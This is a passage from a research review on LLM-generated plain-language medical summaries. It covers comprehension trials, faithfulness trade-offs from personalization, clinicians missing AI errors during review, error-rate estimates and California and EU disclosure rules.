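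The instructions were also unequal. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues refined a long prompt based on Cochrane's current guidance, after earlier prompts had led ChatGPT to invent, omit or alter content. They could not tell whether the human authors had followed the same guidance. Their trial shows that readers can like summaries from a carefully instructed model at least as much as published ones. Guo and colleagues' readers also rated the two kinds of summary alike, so the trials do not contradict each other.

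A Croatian trial published in 2026 randomly assigned 133 patients with non-metastatic breast cancer to read either Cochrane's original Croatian summaries or versions by ChatGPT-4o. One summary was about exercise during treatment and the other about psychological support. Overall, the groups did not differ significantly in comprehension, trust, perceived clarity or intention to apply what they had read.

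The results were also close enough to count as equivalent for those four measures, but not for patients' confidence in their decision, which was higher after ChatGPT's summary on psychological support. However, the researchers added the equivalence tests after the trial, and the trial covered only two ChatGPT summaries, too few to reveal rare errors.

### Summaries based on readers' questions

A model can write a summary for a particular reader, whereas a human-written summary is the same for everyone. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested such summaries with 50 US adults. Each participant first read three expert-written Cochrane summaries. For three other reviews, they then asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions about the abstract, and the model wrote a summary based on the conversation.

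Readers scored an average of 9.83 out of 12 on comprehension with the personalized summaries and 9.03 with the expert ones. The difference of 0.80 has a plausible range of 0.21 to 1.39. Twenty-seven readers scored higher with the personalized summaries, 13 scored lower and 10 scored the same.

Factors other than personalization may explain the higher scores. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice with this kind of test could have raised the later scores. Chan and colleagues chose that order because they feared that skills learned from the chatbot would carry over to the expert summaries. They found no steady improvement within either set of three summaries, which makes practice a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. The personalized summaries were also shorter, averaging 285 words compared with 398, and the chatbot conversation gave readers extra time with the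 material. No group read an ordinary GPT-5.2 summary, so the trial cannot separate these effects.

Readers rated the personalized summaries higher on all nine scales, including simplicity, explanation and faithfulness. But their ratings were almost unrelated to their comprehension, with all correlations between −0.08 and 0.08. Guo and colleagues had found a weak positive link, which a study of 50 people could easily miss. Whether the link is weak or absent, a reader's opinion of a summary is a poor substitute for a comprehension test. For scan reports, Alabed and colleagues pooled mainly readability scores and ratings, including ratings from 387 laypeople, which limits what that research can show about understanding.

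Five readers scored more than one point lower with the personalized summaries. They had averaged 11 out of 12 on the expert ones, so some decline was likely by chance alone. In several cases, though, the conversation with the chatbot seems to have misled them. One reader asked about programmes to improve children's diet and exercise in childcare. The chatbot described what such programmes often include, and the reader then chose answers that contradicted the review, which had found little or no effect.

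Another conversation was about the cough medicines acetylcysteine and carbocysteine. The chatbot emphasised that they were recommended for children over two. When the test asked which age group raised safety concerns, the reader chose this group, but the correct answer was children under two. The chatbot's statement drew attention away from the warning, although it was not exactly wrong.

### The cost of personalization

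Chan and colleagues separately tested the effect of giving a model information about the reader. They gave five models the participants' survey answers, including those about education, health and familiarity with medical topics. The models received the answers either as a list or as a first-person life story that GPT-5.2 had written from them. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2's summaries, where 1 is the best possible score.

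| Information about the reader | Readers' questions answered | Faithfulness | Support for added explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.425 | 0.976 | 0.642 |
| Survey answers as a list | 0.564 | 0.952 | 0.509 |
| Life story | 0.557 | 0.923 | 0.488 |

Both kinds of profile helped the model answer questions that readers had asked, but made its summaries less faithful. With the life story, the summaries fell 7.7 points short of a perfect faithfulness score, up from 2.4. With the list, the model answered slightly more questions and lost less faithfulness, so the life story had no clear advantage for this model.

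To measure faithfulness, the researchers split each summary into single claims. GPT-5.2 checked the claims that restated the abstract against the abstract, giving half marks for partial support. This meant it was judging its own summaries, although it agreed with the majority of three medical annotators 91% of the time in a check on 77 claims. For claims that added background, shown in the last column, GPT-5.2 looked for support in five passages retrieved from PubMed. A true explanation could score zero if the search missed the right passage, so the low scores do not mean that half of the explanations were false.

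When given the life story, a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, also introduced or reinforced bias about a protected group in 6.5% of its summaries, according to GPT-5.2, compared with none when given the list. GPT-5.2 was less reliable at judging bias, agreeing with the majority of human annotators on only 60% of the summaries they checked.

No participants read the summaries in this second test, so it is unknown whether a better fit with the reader's questions would make up for the loss of faithfulness.

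### When the alternative is the original

Cochrane's readers can choose a human-written summary, but most hospital patients have only the professional note, so the useful comparison for them is between that note and a model's version of it.

In *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT4-Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 553 patients at Duke University's health system on eight discharge notes about pneumonia, heart failure, stroke and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each patient read four notes, two in the original and two in GPT-4's plain version. Four multiple-choice questions covered why the patient in the note had come to hospital, what had happened there, which drugs were part of the treatment after discharge, and why a follow-up visit was necessary.

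| Measure | Original note | GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 4 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 16 | 12.6 | 14.9 |
| Reading time | 324 seconds | 158 seconds |

Patients understood the simplified notes far better than the originals, and in half the time. With the original notes, they got about half the answers wrong but still rated their understanding at 12.6 out of 16, so they may not have realised how much they had missed.

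The gains were greater for people with less health knowledge. In a preliminary analysis, Black patients scored 0.63 points lower than white patients on the original notes, after adjustment for other factors, but only 0.22 points lower on GPT-4's versions. These figures come only from people who finished the study. 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news service, reports that 1,039 people enrolled and that those who dropped out were disproportionately Black and without a bachelor's degree. The people who most need a plain version may therefore be underrepresented.

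Kumar and colleagues had also chosen the prompts that gave the most readable and comprehensive versions, so the trial shows how much a well-prepared text can help. A patient who pastes her note into a chatbot may get a worse one. The participants also read notes about other people, whereas a patient reading about her own stroke might be more attentive, or too upset to take in the details.

Two Italian studies also found that readers understood a discharge letter better when GPT-4 wrote it. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, 341 adults recruited online had a median comprehension score of 4 with GPT-4's letter and 2 with a conventional one. Among 791 medical and nursing students, the medians were 4 and 3, so even readers with some training benefited. The researchers assigned letters by whether a person's age was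 odd or even, which is not true randomization but is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The benefit was much smaller in a broader test by Google. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), 4,563 people read original or simplified versions of 31 texts on subjects from biomedicine to law and finance. The share of correct answers was 3.9 percentage points higher among those who read the simplified versions, compared with a gain of 30 points in Kumar and colleagues' trial. The questions and readers differed, but simplification may also help more with discharge notes, because clinicians write them for colleagues.

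Some information remains hard to absorb even in plain language. *AI patient letters improve discharge understanding* describes a test in which participants reported key information from hospital documents, with and without a GPT-4 letter. With the letters, the share of information on preventing complications that they reported in full rose only from 26.7% to 29.9%, and they still did not know 37.3% of it. Simpler wording helped more with concrete instructions than with advice that readers had to interpret.

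### How readers interpret general statements

Even an accurate sentence can mean different things to a doctor and a patient. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events," for example, omits how many people benefit and which ones. Peters and colleagues tested how 192 laypeople and 240 experts interpret such statements. The laypeople had no degree above a bachelor's, and most of the experts worked in psychology or biomedicine.

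Participants read 18 findings, each as a bare general statement, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". They rated how credible each finding was and how widely it applied (from only the people studied to all people) on five-point scales. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the same questions. The table shows how far each group's ratings of the bare general statements were above or below laypeople's.

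| Group | How widely the finding applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Laypeople thought the findings applied more widely than the experts did. A clinician reviewing a summary may therefore approve a sentence because she reads it narrowly, while her patient takes it as a guarantee. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, which suggests that knowledge of the subject matters more than general education. However, those groups were small.

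The models rated the statements as broader and more credible than any of the human groups did. These ratings show that the models associate general statements with wide scope and strong evidence, which may help explain why models use them so often in summaries. Peters and colleagues caution that such ratings do not reveal beliefs.

Participants in all groups rated a finding as applying less widely when it was in the past tense (by 0.36 points) or hedged (by 0.30). Hedged findings also seemed slightly less credible to them. Dropping a "might" therefore changes what readers take from a sentence, though not by much on average. Judging from the published figures, laypeople lowered their ratings by only about a quarter of a point for the past tense, compared with three quarters for psychologists.

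*Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025) found that readers thought health headlines phrased as general claims applied slightly more widely than headlines with the word "some", but no more widely than headlines in the past tense. The researchers concluded that writers must state limits explicitly.

The overgeneralization rates in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment include changes from past to present tense, which lay readers may barely notice. The past-tense reporting they recommend may therefore not protect patients much. Stating who was studied would probably help more. The past tense can also create a new misunderstanding. One of Peters and colleagues' participants pointed out that "was an effective treatment" could suggest that the treatment no longer works.

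### Full marks for a false summary

Comprehension tests can miss errors in a summary when the questions can be answered from the summary alone. Suppose a model rewrites the invented claim about the balance class to say that the class prevents broken bones instead of falls. Asked what the class prevents, a reader answers "broken bones". If the test writer worked from the model's summary, that answer is marked correct even though the claim is false.

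Asking the same questions about every version gives some protection if the correct answers come from the source or a sound human summary. The answer "broken bones" would then be marked wrong. But an error lowers the score only if a question covers it. As with the multiple-choice questions in Kou's system, readers can still reach the right answer from a summary that has lost "probably".

The trials share this problem to varying degrees. Guo and colleagues asked only three questions per summary. In *RELAY*, the medical annotators who selected the questions left out details of the studies' methods, so a missing comparator could easily go unnoticed. Kumar and colleagues asked which drug was part of the patient's treatment. A reader could answer correctly even if the model had changed the dose or left out another drug. In the study by Zaretsky and colleagues, reviewers raised safety concerns in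 18 of 100 reviews of simplified discharge notes, and a test with four questions could miss most such problems.

To measure the harm, researchers would have to vary the accuracy of the text on purpose. They could randomly give readers one of three texts about an invented patient: the professional source, a faithful plain version, or that plain version with one realistic error, such as describing a possible brain tumour as confirmed. Readers would then answer questions written by people who had seen only the source. The questions would cover certainty and scope and include the option "the text does not say". Readers would also state what they would do next, such as stop a drug or skip an appointment, and how sure they were.

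The difference between the first two groups would measure the benefit of plain language, and the difference between the last two would measure the harm of the error. Combined with the error rate from expert reviews, they would give an overall result:

net benefit = gain from a faithful version − (error rate × harm per error)

*But it sounded confident* describes an experiment in which researchers varied whether a chatbot's medical advice was accurate, whether it sounded confident or tentative, and whether it came with a disclaimer. Participants trusted inaccurate advice less and often, but not always, recognised that it was wrong. The tone made little difference to how confident they thought the chatbot was, and disclaimers did not reliably make them more willing to seek a second opinion.

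People may find it easier to spot bad advice about familiar symptoms than a changed result in a summary. A reader can use common sense to reject advice to ignore chest pain, but not to work out whether a trial measured falls or fractures.

Models cannot yet replace human readers in such trials. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* compared four models' simulated answers with those of 99 people. For three of the summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted with near certainty that patients would find key facts, while most people said that the information was unclear or that they did not know.

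### Hard text also has a cost

That result also shows what happens if patients receive only the original. The accuracy of a complicated note doesn't make a patient safer if she can't find her follow-up instructions in it. Errors in a plain version have to be weighed against the misunderstandings it prevents.

A rough calculation with Kumar and colleagues' results favours the plain version. Its readers answered, on average, 1.2 more questions out of 4 correctly. If 18% of such versions had a further error that the test missed, and each error led the reader to get one more answer wrong, the average loss would be 0.18 answers. The errors would have to be far more common, or far more damaging, to cancel the gain.

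Readers' mistakes could be more damaging than their test scores suggest, because a test gives every question the same weight. Knowing why she was admitted and knowing which drug to take each earn a patient one point, but a mistake about the drug could put her back in hospital. A clear but false sentence may also be harder to recover from than a confusing one, because a patient who doesn't realize she has misunderstood has no reason to call the ward. In Kumar and colleagues' trial, confidence rose by 45% with GPT-4's versions, which is good for readers who understood correctly but a risk for those who did not.

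The case for a model's version is weaker when a good human summary exists. Cochrane's summaries are already readable, and the trials that tested comprehension disagree on whether a model's version helps readers more, less or about the same.

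## Use with patients, human review and rules

Patients get simplified medical text from hospital portals, phone apps, chatbots and search engines. A clinician sometimes reads the text first, but often the patient is the first person to read it, and nobody compares it with the source.

### Tools already in use

In August 2026, Oracle Health, which supplies electronic record systems to hospitals, made a new patient portal generally available in the United States. *Oracle Health Launches EHR-Integrated AI Assistant for Plain-Language Records* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the portal explains records in plain language and lets patients arrange appointments in everyday words. The same month, the hospital group Atlantic Health added an assistant called PatientGPT to its MyChart patient portal. *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the assistant offers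 personalized guidance and same-day virtual care. Because guidance goes further than simplification, it gives a model more room to add advice that the record does not support.

When a patient portal generates an explanation instantly on request, a clinician cannot approve it before the patient sees it. The hospital is still responsible for the tool. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that AI in clinical settings is subject to professional licensing, malpractice liability, medical-device regulation and institutional review.

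Consumer chatbots and search engines are outside that system. Google shows AI summaries above its results for health questions, and OpenAI offers a health version of ChatGPT. By March 2026, about a third of US adults reported using AI for health information or advice. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations.

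He had asked ChatGPT for advice rather than a simpler version of a text, but his doctors would have had the same problem either way. They could not retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what ChatGPT had written. Only the company has a record of such exchanges, and a patient who was wrongly reassured may never connect a late diagnosis with a chatbot's answer. The lack of reported harm from patients simplifying scan reports at home is therefore weak evidence that the practice is safe.

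Clinicians check some AI text in portals, including draft replies to patients' messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers built a tool that compares AI drafts with real replies. According to the title, errors in a draft can use up the time it was meant to save.

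### An app that explains medical notes

In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, Lamb (2026) evaluated Patiently AI, a public app based on GPT-4o. A user enters a clinician's note and chooses an audience (adult, teenager, child or carer) and a tone (informative, friendly or reassuring). Lamb had GPT-4o write ten invented notes and ran each note three times through each of seven combinations of audience and tone. The 210 explanations had an average Flesch-Kincaid grade of 7.6, compared with 10.6 for the notes.

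Fifteen reviewers with health-related jobs then compared the same ten explanations with their source notes. They rated the explanations' accuracy 4.49 out of 5 on average, and in 131 of the 150 ratings (87.3%) they found nothing unsafe or misleading. In the other 19, they raised a safety concern. Eight concerns were about simplification that could make a condition seem less serious, six about general advice that was not in the note, and five about wording that patients could misunderstand.

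The 87.3% figure is a share of individual ratings. The app looks much less safe when counted by explanation, because nine of the ten explanations received at least one safety flag. The explanation with the most flags was a reassuring one for the carer of someone who falls because of low blood pressure on standing. Five of the 15 reviewers considered it unsafe or misleading, so if a hospital had asked one of them at random to approve it, it would have had a two-in-three chance of passing.

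Lamb also surveyed 54 people recruited online. They preferred the app's version in 70% of responses and answered 98.1% of comprehension questions correctly. They had also seen the original notes, and no group answered from the originals alone, so the survey does not show how much the app improved understanding. The notes were tidier than many real ones. Lamb, a medical writer and the study's only author, checked that they were plausible, but no practising clinician did.

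Lamb recommends comparing each explanation with the source note before sharing it, because the model's output varies from one attempt to the next. Clinicians who use the app can make this comparison, but patients who need it to understand their notes cannot.

### What doctors catch before they sign

Most researchers who recommend simplified text also recommend that a clinician check it. The review *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* found 28 studies of plain-language scan summaries meant for supervised use, and the amount of correction the summaries needed varied with the clinical context. A trial at a children's emergency department measured how well this checking works. The researchers released the results as a preprint in October, and Yesil (2026) describes them in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*.

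The researchers randomly assigned 153 children going home from the hospital to one of two kinds of discharge document. Staff assembled one kind from standard templates. For the other, an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, which a doctor could edit before signing. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

| Error in the AI draft | Number | Corrected by doctors | Missed |
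|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 (18%) |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 (73%) |

The true detection rates are uncertain because there were so few errors. Doctors could plausibly catch anywhere from 13% to 48% of wrong expansions and from 62% to 93% of unsupported additions. These ranges do not overlap, so doctors probably do catch unsupported additions more often.

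Doctors in the trial most often missed wrongly expanded abbreviations. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate. A wrong expansion looks like a normal medical phrase, so a doctor who skims the sentence has no reason to stop, whereas a doctor who has just examined the child may notice an invented symptom. Wrong expansions can also be among the most harmful errors. In the Munich study of scan reports, ChatGPT misread "DD" and turned a possible brain tumour into a diagnosis.

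The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they were not simply approving everything. Yesil concludes that hospitals should compare the unedited drafts with the signed documents to see which errors remain, rather than treat the number of edits as proof of safety.

The trial's assessors rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records for doctors as seriously consequential. But only 58 of those records were AI-assisted, so the true rate of serious errors with AI could still be as high as about 5%. Families' understanding was practically the same in both groups, with a difference of −0.01 and a plausible range of −0.12 to 0.10, so the AI drafts brought no measurable gain in comprehension to offset the errors. The trial took place at a single centre and did not follow the children's health after they went home.

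### Omissions and trust in the draft

The trial's detection figures do not cover omissions, which were the most common complaint about simplified discharge notes in New York. To notice an omission, a reviewer has to remember or look up the missing information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects published detection rates. In one study, clinicians who had the source beside the summary found 50.4% of the omissions, which the paper calls an optimistic upper bound. In another, twelve radiologists looked for words missing from reports where the remaining text showed that something was missing. They found 61.8% on average, with individual scores from 42% to 92%. Their task was easier than checking a summary, which can leave out a whole side effect and still read well.

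The 50.4% comes from the team that built CARE, the program that flags doubtful sentences for a human reader. In an experiment by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents, some with the program's flags and some without. They marked important source sentences that were missing from the summary, then edited it. According to an automatic check by GPT-5, their editing lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points whether or not they had seen flags. Reviews also took about the same time with flags (11.3 minutes) as without (11.4 minutes). Clinicians independently marked only about half of the sentences that the program flagged. They may have missed the others or considered them unimportant. The results are preliminary because the experiment involved only three clinicians and no real patients, but they give little support to the idea that software flags will make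 reviewers thorough.

Other evidence on human review is more favourable. The review *For the record* cites a study in which human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, speech recognition errors are easier to spot than an LLM's because they are often words that make no sense in context. The review also reports that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note.

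Reviewers may also trust a draft because a computer produced it, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

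Reviewers of simplified reports are in a similar position to people choosing categories for X-ray images, although checking a text is a different task and a real system might be wrong less often than these suggestions were. After dozens of accurate drafts, reviewers have good reason to expect the next one to be accurate too, and with serious errors in fewer than one report in a hundred, they get almost no practice at finding them.

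Editing can also make a draft worse. JUCM, a journal for urgent care clinicians, describes a South Korean study in which six emergency doctors wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, by hand and with AI drafts. On a five-point scale, completeness averaged 4.03 for the handwritten notes, 4.34 for the unedited drafts and 4.23 for the drafts after doctors had edited them. The doctors had apparently removed some details that the assessors wanted to keep. The edited drafts still scored higher than the handwritten notes for completeness, correctness and usefulness.

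### What review could leave behind

A rough calculation shows how much these detection rates matter. Imagine a hospital group that sends out 10,000 simplified scan reports a month. The number is invented, but the other figures come from published studies. The expected number of serious errors that reach patients is:

serious errors reaching patients = reports issued × serious-error rate × share that reviewers miss

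The pooled rate of clinically significant errors in simplified scan reports, 0.9%, gives 90 serious errors a month before review.

| Share missed | Source of the figure | Serious errors reaching patients each month |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Unsupported additions in the children's emergency trial | 16 |
| 50% | Omissions, with the source beside the summary | 45 |
| 73% | Wrong abbreviation expansions in the same trial | 65 |
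| 100% | No review | 90 |

Review prevents harm in every row, but it could stop most of the serious errors or only about a quarter, depending on the kind of error. The detection figures include minor errors, and doctors may be better at catching serious ones, but a busy doctor may also read less carefully than one in a study. The 0.9% is uncertain too, because it comes from only two studies.

Review also takes staff time. In the CARE experiment, clinicians without flags spent about 8.4 seconds on each source sentence. At that speed, reviewing a 15-sentence scan report takes about two minutes, and reviewing 10,000 such reports takes 350 hours, about a month's work for two full-time clinicians. A hospital that allows less time will probably miss more errors.

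### Grading errors by possible harm

Reviewers cannot catch every error, so a hospital needs to know which ones matter most. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for testing medical summaries during development. It includes a classification of errors, a procedure for comparing successive versions of a system and a separate assessment of the harm that errors could cause. Most of the team worked at Tortus AI, a London company.

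An AI model can seem unusable if its errors are counted without assessing their potential harm. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) measured both the frequency of errors and their potential harm. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each summarised the same 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Only 33% of GPT-4's summaries were free of errors, while 42% contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant. But the average score for the potential harm of errors was 0.57 out of 7, and only three errors scored 4 (potential permanent harm) or higher.

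If those three errors came from the 200 summaries by both models, at most 1.5% of the summaries had one. Using 1.5% in the hospital group calculation would raise every result by about two thirds. Those models are old and the summaries were not for patients, so 0.9% is the better match, but the two estimates are not far apart.

The inaccuracies and invented details were most common in the summary's care plan. A reviewer with two minutes could therefore start with the drugs, doses and appointments. Omissions were concentrated in the patient's account of the problem and the physical examination, so a quick look at the plan would miss many of them.

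Harm grades are useful only if they reflect what a patient might do. Loose wording about a worn tendon is unlikely to change anyone's decision, but dropping "possible" before the name of a cancer could. An error that looks minor to a doctor may be serious for a particular patient, for example if the summary leaves out a warning about a drug she already takes. Clinicians disagreed widely about accuracy and safety in earlier studies, so at least two people should grade each error independently.

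A hospital could require a tool to pass a test with no errors of the most serious grade before releasing it. Finding no such errors in 300 summaries rules out only rates above about 1%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 summaries with no such errors. Reviewers who miss half of the errors could not establish that any of these summaries were free of them.

### Showing the source and fixing the wording

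Hospitals can also show the source beside the summary, which lets a clinician check a doubtful phrase at once. But the clinicians in the CARE experiment had the source in front of them and still missed about half of the omissions. Patients gain less from seeing the source because many of them misunderstand it, as the trial at Duke University showed.

Linking each sentence of the summary to its source sentence might help more. If the summary says "you may have pneumonia", a link could open the radiologist's sentence with the word "possible" highlighted. The patient could then ask about that sentence at her next appointment even if she did not understand the rest of the report. The links would not reveal omissions unless the program also listed the source sentences that the summary did not use.

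Another approach is to stop the model from rewriting the most important words. A program could copy drug names, doses and dates directly from the record. It could also replace common phrases of uncertainty with plain, clinician-approved versions, so that "cannot exclude" always became "the scan cannot rule out". Cochrane's writers already use set wording for each combination of effect size and certainty.

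The closest experimental evidence is about instructions, which a model can ignore, rather than fixed wording. When Belem and colleagues told models to keep the original certainty of scientific findings, about 40% of the rewritten findings still changed it. Fixed wording should prevent more of these changes because a program can reject any output that lacks an approved phrase. But this check can't ensure that the phrase is attached to the right claim or that patients understand it.

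An approved list of abbreviations would address the errors that doctors missed most often in the children's emergency trial. "MS" has several meanings, including multiple sclerosis and mitral stenosis, so each department would need its own list, and the program would have to ask the doctor whenever the meaning was unclear. A doctor who has to choose between the two conditions is less likely to overlook the difference than one who only approves a finished sentence.

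### What the law requires

A California law, AB 3030, has regulated AI-written messages to patients since January 1, 2025. Health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their clinical information must disclose this and explain how to contact a human. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat. The law exempts any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed. It does not apply when a patient pastes her own report into a consumer chatbot.

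The European Union's AI Act also relies on disclosure. DeVerna and colleagues note that it requires developers to mark AI output in machine-readable form and requires labels on AI-generated text published on matters of public interest. Text is exempt from labelling if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the labelling duty. A web page about a new treatment could need a label, but a discharge note for one patient probably would not, because the hospital does not publish it.

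Both exceptions depend on whether a human has reviewed the text, not on how many errors the review catches. In the children's emergency trial, doctors reviewing the drafts missed 16 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. Under California's exemption, a hospital could give out documents reviewed in the same way without mentioning AI, so patients would not get the warning that might have led them to question a strange phrase.

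The exemptions have a reasonable purpose. A notice on every message would soon lose its effect, and a doctor who signs a document takes responsibility for it, whatever software she used. The exemptions also give hospitals a reason to have someone read the text, but they apply whether that person compares it carefully with the source or only glances at it.

EU rules on clinical trials instead specify what lay summaries must contain. Sponsors must cover subjects such as the participants, the adverse reactions and the overall results, whether a person or a model writes the summary. A checklist based on these requirements would show whether a summary described the participants, but not whether the description was correct. The regulation sets no test of whether the lay summary agrees with the technical results.

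None of these rules sets a standard of accuracy for simplified text. Malpractice law can penalise a hospital for a harmful error, but only after the harm, and only if someone traces it to the text. DeVerna and colleagues want people to have a right to records of their health conversations with AI systems, and authorities to collect reports of harm, as they already do for drugs. They also call for independent researchers to have access to the systems, since a company that reports on itself decides which harms to count. They warn that a right of access for researchers may achieve little on its own, because very large online platforms already have to give researchers access under EU law and have fallen well short of doing so.

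### Releasing now or waiting

Supporters of release can point out that text written by doctors has faults too. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that rushed doctors routinely write incomplete discharge summaries, while AI drafts generated from electronic records reduced later safety risks and doctors approved of them. Spangler (2026), in *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better*, reports that researchers at Stony Brook University found that AI-written care plans for patients leaving hospital were simpler and more concise than doctors' own.

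TechTarget, a technology news publisher, describes a ten-week pilot in routine work at Stanford, in which a system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays each night. Eleven doctors received the drafts by secure email and could use or ignore them. The researchers found a low potential for harm, modest time savings and less burnout. The summaries were part of the discharge notes, so the pilot is better evidence of the safety of drafts that doctors review than of how well patients understand them.

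Delaying the use of plain versions also has risks, because a patient without one may give her note to a chatbot. No clinician checks the chatbot's answer, and her doctor has no record of it. A hospital that provides plain versions can at least choose the model, test the instructions, keep every output and provide a phone number for questions.

The argument for waiting is that the safeguards are less reliable than hospitals and lawmakers assume. A doctor can sign a text without catching its errors, and a patient who is told that AI wrote it still doesn't know which sentence is wrong. The benefit is also uncertain in some settings, since families in the children's emergency trial understood the AI-assisted documents no better than the standard ones.

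Hospitals may not be using the best models either. Some will prefer a model that runs on their own computers, as the children's hospital did, because it keeps records private. Small models did badly in the Spanish study described by Healthcare in Europe. A hospital that installs a small model can't assume it will do as well as a large commercial model did in tests.

A limited release could provide some of the missing evidence. A hospital could keep the drafts and approved versions of 3,000 simplified scan reports and have a second team compare them slowly with the sources. At a serious-error rate of 0.9%, the drafts would contain about 27 serious errors, enough to estimate, to within about 19 percentage points, the share that the first reviewers missed. The second team would have to find any serious errors left in the approved reports soon enough to warn the patients affected.
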